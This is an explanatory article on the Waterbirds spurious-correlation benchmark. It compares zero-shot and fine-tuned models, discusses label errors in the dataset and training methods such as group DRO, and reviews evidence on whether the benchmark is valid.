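SAM 3 is an image segmentation model, used here as a classifier. Qwen3-VL did best of the three zero-shot models, but its prompt included an instruction to ignore the background, and it still misclassified 29% of its worst group. CLIP's worst group was probably landbirds on water. Its overall accuracy was 60.0%, and landbirds make up 78% of the test images, so it must have misclassified almost a third of them.

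These are mostly openly available models of moderate size, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial systems of 2026.

### Why they still show a gap

The makers of Waterbirds exaggerated a correlation that also exists in ordinary photographs, where gulls and ducks usually appear near water. A model trained on captioned photographs can learn this correlation even if none of them come from Waterbirds. *SpurLens* likewise distinguishes correlations that a benchmark's training set creates from those that arise naturally.

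Results on CelebA give some support to this explanation. Yang, Nushi and colleagues left CelebA out of their study because CLIP's accuracy didn't fall for blond men, the group on which networks trained on CelebA do worst. The rarity of blond men in CelebA's training set can affect only models trained on that set.

The captions may also contribute, because the word "waterbird" contains "water" and its caption vector may therefore be similar to that of any picture of water. Researchers therefore test several wordings. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) includes captions that name both the bird and the scene, such as "A photo of a waterbird in lake".

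The worst group probably varies because some models favour one answer over the other. The formula used above to separate the effects of bird, background and class size can also be fitted to these models. The bird term measures how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of bird, the background term measures how far the scenery shifts its answers, and the offset measures its general preference for "landbird". The fits below are calculated from the published accuracies and don't come from the papers. The last column gives the accuracy both minority groups would have if the offset were zero.

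| Model | Bird | Background | Offset | Minority groups without offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained with ERM (worked example) | 1.34 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 70% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.70 | −0.06 | 52% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 67% |
| Qwen | 1.15 | 0.53 | −0.10 | 73% |
| LLaVA | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1.11 | 43% |

The two models with a large offset rarely predict "waterbird", so they do worst on waterbirds on land. The other two are slightly biased towards "waterbird" and do worst on landbirds on water.

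The CLIP transformer's background term is only about half as large as the trained ResNet-50's, even though its worst-group accuracy is much lower, at 34.0% compared with 60%. Worst-group accuracy alone would therefore exaggerate how much the transformer depends on the background. By this fit, about half of its errors on waterbirds on land come from a general bias against the waterbird label, which a different caption or decision threshold might correct.

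All four zero-shot models have a smaller bird term than the trained network. They may be worse at recognizing birds, but they also haven't been trained on the dataset's definition of "waterbird". A trained network learns from the labels that kingfishers count as landbirds. If a zero-shot model classifies a kingfisher as a waterbird, that counts as an error, even though the answer is reasonable and may have nothing to do with the background.

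### Training CLIP on the correlated images

Yang, Nushi and colleagues also trained both CLIP models on Waterbirds, updating only the projection layers, which map the outputs of the image and text networks into a shared space. They compared ERM and group DRO with CLIP's own training loss, using captions made from the class names. Their method adds terms to CLIP's loss to push apart the vectors of different classes and of different backgrounds. They chose each checkpoint by worst-group validation accuracy.

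| Training | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, worst group | ViT-L/14, average | ViT-L/14, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 44.9% | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| ERM | 93.5% | 54.4% | 96.8% | 58.1% |
| Group DRO | 83.3% | 73.7% | 94.1% | 90.8% |
| CLIP's own loss | 81.3% | 77.1% | 97.2% | 89.7% |
| CLIP's loss with added terms | 83.2% | 77.5% | 96.9% | 90.5% |

With ERM, the transformer's worst-group accuracy was 58.1%, about the same as the 60.0% of the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained in 2019. Pretraining on millions of captioned images didn't prevent the failure. But group DRO reached 90.8% by training only the layers on top of the frozen image network, so that network must have contained good information about birds. This agrees with the earlier results from last-layer retraining.

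The smaller CLIP model did worse. Every method that raised its worst-group accuracy above 70% lowered its average accuracy by more than 6 points compared with no training, so its features probably separate the birds less clearly.

The added terms improved accuracy over CLIP's own loss by only 0.4 points for the ResNet-50 and 0.8 for the transformer, both less than one standard error. Yang, Nushi and colleagues base their case partly on heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced the answer. They compared how much the heat maps for the correct and the wrong class overlapped with the bird. A score of 0.5 means equal overlap, and a higher score means the correct class's map overlapped more. On the ResNet-50's worst group, the score was 0.479 before training, 0.128 after training with CLIP's own loss and 0.587 with the added terms.

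Accuracy on that group rose from 44.9% to 77.1% while the heat-map score fell from 0.479 to 0.128. Either the model often classified images correctly without relying on the bird, or the heat maps are a poor guide to what it relied on. The paper acknowledges that such heat maps are imperfect, and its experiments don't show which explanation is right.

### Landbirds labelled as waterbirds

In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) reported that some landbird species in the dataset are labeled "waterbird", which they attributed to similar species names. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) list the western wood pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark among them.

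The errors probably came from using a text search for "tern" to select terns, which would also match "eastern" and "western" in the names of these three landbirds. The green-tailed towhee, a close relative without "tern" in its name, is labeled correctly. The species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marks all three species as waterbirds.

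The bird collection has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, or about 59 per species, so the three affected species should account for roughly 177 images, or 6.6% of the 2,663 labelled as waterbirds. About 87 of the 177 should be in the test set, split evenly between the two backgrounds, and only about four should be among the 56 training images of waterbirds on land.

By this estimate, a classifier that identified every bird correctly would score only about 93% on waterbirds on land, because around 43 of the 642 test images have the wrong label. Several of the best published results are close to this figure, including the 92.9% for last-layer retraining. A network can exceed it, however, by learning from the training images to call eastern towhees waterbirds, since all of them have that wrong label. The ConvNeXt that reached 97.2% after last-layer retraining probably did this. A zero-shot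 model isn't trained on these images, so it can't learn the error.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also found that some of the background photographs already contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" could show a waterbird as well. They removed these images by hand, corrected the species labels and released a new version of the dataset.

### Results on the corrected images

On the corrected dataset, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% for ERM, which they contrast with the 60% reported in 2019. If the corrections caused the whole difference, label and image errors would account for about half of the original failures on waterbirds on land.

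The corrections probably caused much less than that. Published ERM results on the uncorrected dataset range from 60% to 85.5%, depending on the settings and how researchers choose the checkpoint. A network with 60% accuracy classifies about 385 of the 642 test images correctly. Even if it got all 43 mislabelled images wrong, removing them would raise its accuracy only to 64%. Cleaner training images and the removal of extra birds could also raise accuracy, but only a comparison of both versions under the same settings would show how much. Group DRO reached 89.3% on the corrected images, slightly less than the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported on the originals.

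The effect appears smaller in Jo and colleagues' results, where worst-group accuracy for group DRO is 90.6% with the original labels and 94.1% with corrected ones. This 3.5-point increase is about what one would expect if group DRO had been getting roughly half of the mislabelled test images wrong.

The corrections don't remove the gap. ERM's average accuracy on the corrected dataset was 94.0%, still 13 points above its worst-group accuracy. Errors of a few points matter more when researchers compare the best methods, which often differ by less.

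### Different species in training and testing

Group DRO and similar methods assume that a group's training images are representative of it, which is doubtful for waterbirds on land. The images labelled as waterbirds come from about 45 species, and only 56 of the training images show them on land. If those 56 were a random draw from 45 equally common species, about 13 species would appear on land only in the test images.

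Jo and colleagues made this difference extreme. In their *Shifted Waterbirds*, the training images of waterbirds on land show only waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, while the test images of that group show only seabirds, such as gulls and albatrosses. They also corrected the three mislabelled species.

Their training method extends group DRO by preparing the network for changes within each group. Let $z(x)$ be the features entering the final layer and *h* the final layer itself. For each image, the method looks for the features $z'$ within a distance $\epsilon_g$ of the real ones that would give the highest loss, and trains on those:

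$$\min_\theta \max_g\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\Big[\max_{\lVert z' - z(x)\rVert \le \epsilon_g} \ell\big(h(z'),\, y\big)\Big], \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

A group with few images gets a larger allowance. For waterbirds on land, it is almost eight times as large as for landbirds on land, since $\sqrt{3{,}498/56}$ is 7.9. The size adjustment from 2019 shrinks with group size in the same way, but this allowance also changes the gradients directly. For small distances, the method is approximately the same as adding a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the features:

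$$\ell\big(h(z(x)), y\big) + \epsilon_g\, \big\lVert \nabla_z\, \ell\big(h(z(x)), y\big) \big\rVert$$

The table gives worst-group accuracies averaged over three runs. LISA trains on mixtures of pairs of images, and PDE starts from a small balanced set and gradually adds data. The last-layer retraining here used training images.

| Method | Original dataset | Corrected labels | Shifted species |
|---|---|---|---|
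| Group DRO | 90.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% |
| Jo and colleagues | 90.8% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.2% | – | 89.2% |
| PDE | 90.3% | – | 84.4% |
| LISA | 89.2% | – | 79.1% |

Group DRO's accuracy was 2.4 points lower on the shifted species than on the corrected dataset, and the new method's was 1.4 points lower. LISA lost at least 10 points. Group DRO seems to do better on the shifted species than on the original dataset only because the shifted version has corrected labels. The shift therefore harmed some methods much more than others that had scored almost the same on the original dataset.

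The small variation between runs understates the uncertainty in the new method's 2-point lead over group DRO on the shifted species, because every run was tested on the same few hundred images. The lead was larger, 72.1% to 59.8%, on a version of CelebA in which the blond men wore glasses only in the test images. But few of the blond men in CelebA's small test group wear glasses, so a handful of photographs could change these figures substantially.

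### Agreement with other benchmarks

People use Waterbirds to decide which training method is best, so it matters whether other datasets lead to the same choice. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined the results that Yang, Zhang and colleagues had published for 22 methods. Across the methods, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only mildly correlated with that on CelebA, and negatively correlated with that on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

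Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark of this kind:

- *ERM failure*: networks trained with ERM should have clearly different accuracies on different groups.
- *Discriminative power*: different methods should have different worst-group accuracies.
- *Convergent validity*: the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

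The last requirement depends on what counts as similar. Bell and colleagues compare benchmarks by how much the spurious correlation adds to the difficulty of the task. They train the same network once with ERM and once with reweighting, then compare how probable each network considers the correct labels of the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

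*K* is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models explain the same data. A high *K* means the network does much better on the worst group when training discourages it from using the correlation. If *K* is an average per image in natural logarithms, the Waterbirds value of 1.32 means the reweighted network typically gives the correct label 3.7 times the probability that the ERM network does.

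As a check, Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds and measured *K* again. *K* rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds or replaced them with grey. They then built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds instead of water and land. Its *K* was also 1.32.

The table gives some of their results. ERM failure is the standard deviation of accuracy across groups, and discriminative power is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods, both in percentage points. Convergent validity measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks declines as the difference in *K* grows.

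| Benchmark | *K* | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

Waterbirds meets all three requirements and ties with its copy for the highest convergent validity. MultiNLI fails the third requirement. ImageNetBG, which tests whether networks recognize objects without their usual backgrounds, fails all three.

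The disagreement with NICO++ is therefore not evidence against Waterbirds. NICO++ has a *K* of −0.47, which means that reweighting made the network perform worse on its worst group. Spurious correlation is probably not the main difficulty there, so there is no reason to expect help from a method meant to stop a network from using the background. The two benchmarks differ by 1.79 in *K*. With a slope of 0.41, the expected correlation between their results is about 0.73 lower than for two benchmarks with the same *K*.

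But the case for Waterbirds is weaker than its score suggests. The benchmarks used for comparison included Citybirds, which is nearly a copy of Waterbirds, and close agreement between the two would raise the convergent validity of both. The measure is also somewhat circular, because *K* depends on how much reweighting helps, and many of the methods being ranked are similar to reweighting. Bell and colleagues found almost the same results when they used group DRO to calculate *K*, but group DRO also works by giving rare groups more weight.

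Waterbirds is also poor at separating the best methods. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, LISA came first on Waterbirds with 87.0%, followed by reweighting (86.7%), resampling (85.6%) and group DRO (84.8%). The standard error at this level is about 1.4 points, so the order of these four is uncertain.

They advise calculating *K* for a new dataset and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. In a test on eight datasets, this gave the best result on five. They also tried it on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, where image classifiers do worse on some regions. Its *K* was low, and choosing the method this way raised worst-group accuracy only from 58.7% to 59.3%. When a gap between groups has causes other than a spurious correlation, methods developed on Waterbirds may do little to close it.

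### More than one shortcut

Waterbirds has one deliberate and known shortcut, the background, but ordinary photographs can contain several that nobody has listed. Yang, Nushi and colleagues searched for them in ImageNet by running an object detector over the images and comparing CLIP's accuracy with and without each detected object. CLIP with a ResNet-50 recognized only 30.8% of babies' pacifiers when there was no baby in the picture, 69 percentage points lower than when there was one. It also recognized can openers better beside a can and erasers better in a hand.

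Ordinary training (ERM) corrected the pacifier error. After ERM training on two classes, pacifiers and water bottles, accuracy on pacifiers without a baby was 96.2%, as high as with the method designed to remove the correlation between pacifiers and babies. The test used only 50 images per class, and telling a pacifier from a bottle is easier than choosing among ImageNet's thousand classes. Still, ERM didn't fail on these photographs the way it does on Waterbirds.

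A 2022 study known as "Whac-A-Mole" found that when images contain several shortcuts, methods that reduce reliance on one can increase reliance on another. The gradient starvation calculation may explain why. Suppose an image has two shortcuts, each of which agrees with the label 95% of the time, independently of the other within each class. Once a network has learned one of them, the gradients for learning the other shortcut and the core feature are each only 19% of their initial values. If training then suppresses the first shortcut, both gradients recover, and the network will learn whichever feature is easier, which may be the second shortcut.

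Some methods that do well on Waterbirds are more exposed to this problem than others. *Automated Background Swapping* trains a network to separate birds from backgrounds, using 287 images with labelled regions, and then pastes the birds onto other backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 92.2% even when the training set contained no minority groups, a setting in which group DRO fails. But the method repeats the cutting and pasting that produced Waterbirds, and it can't remove a shortcut on the object itself.

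*MaskTune* requires no assumption about where the shortcut is. It trains a network with ERM, covers the parts of each training image that most influenced the network's answer, and trains for one more epoch on the covered images so that the network has to use other features. This raised worst-group accuracy on the corrected Waterbirds images from 80.8% to 86.4% without group labels. But the masking may cover the bird instead of the background, and the network may learn another shortcut next. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues therefore tested a version that repeats the masking for images with several spurious features.
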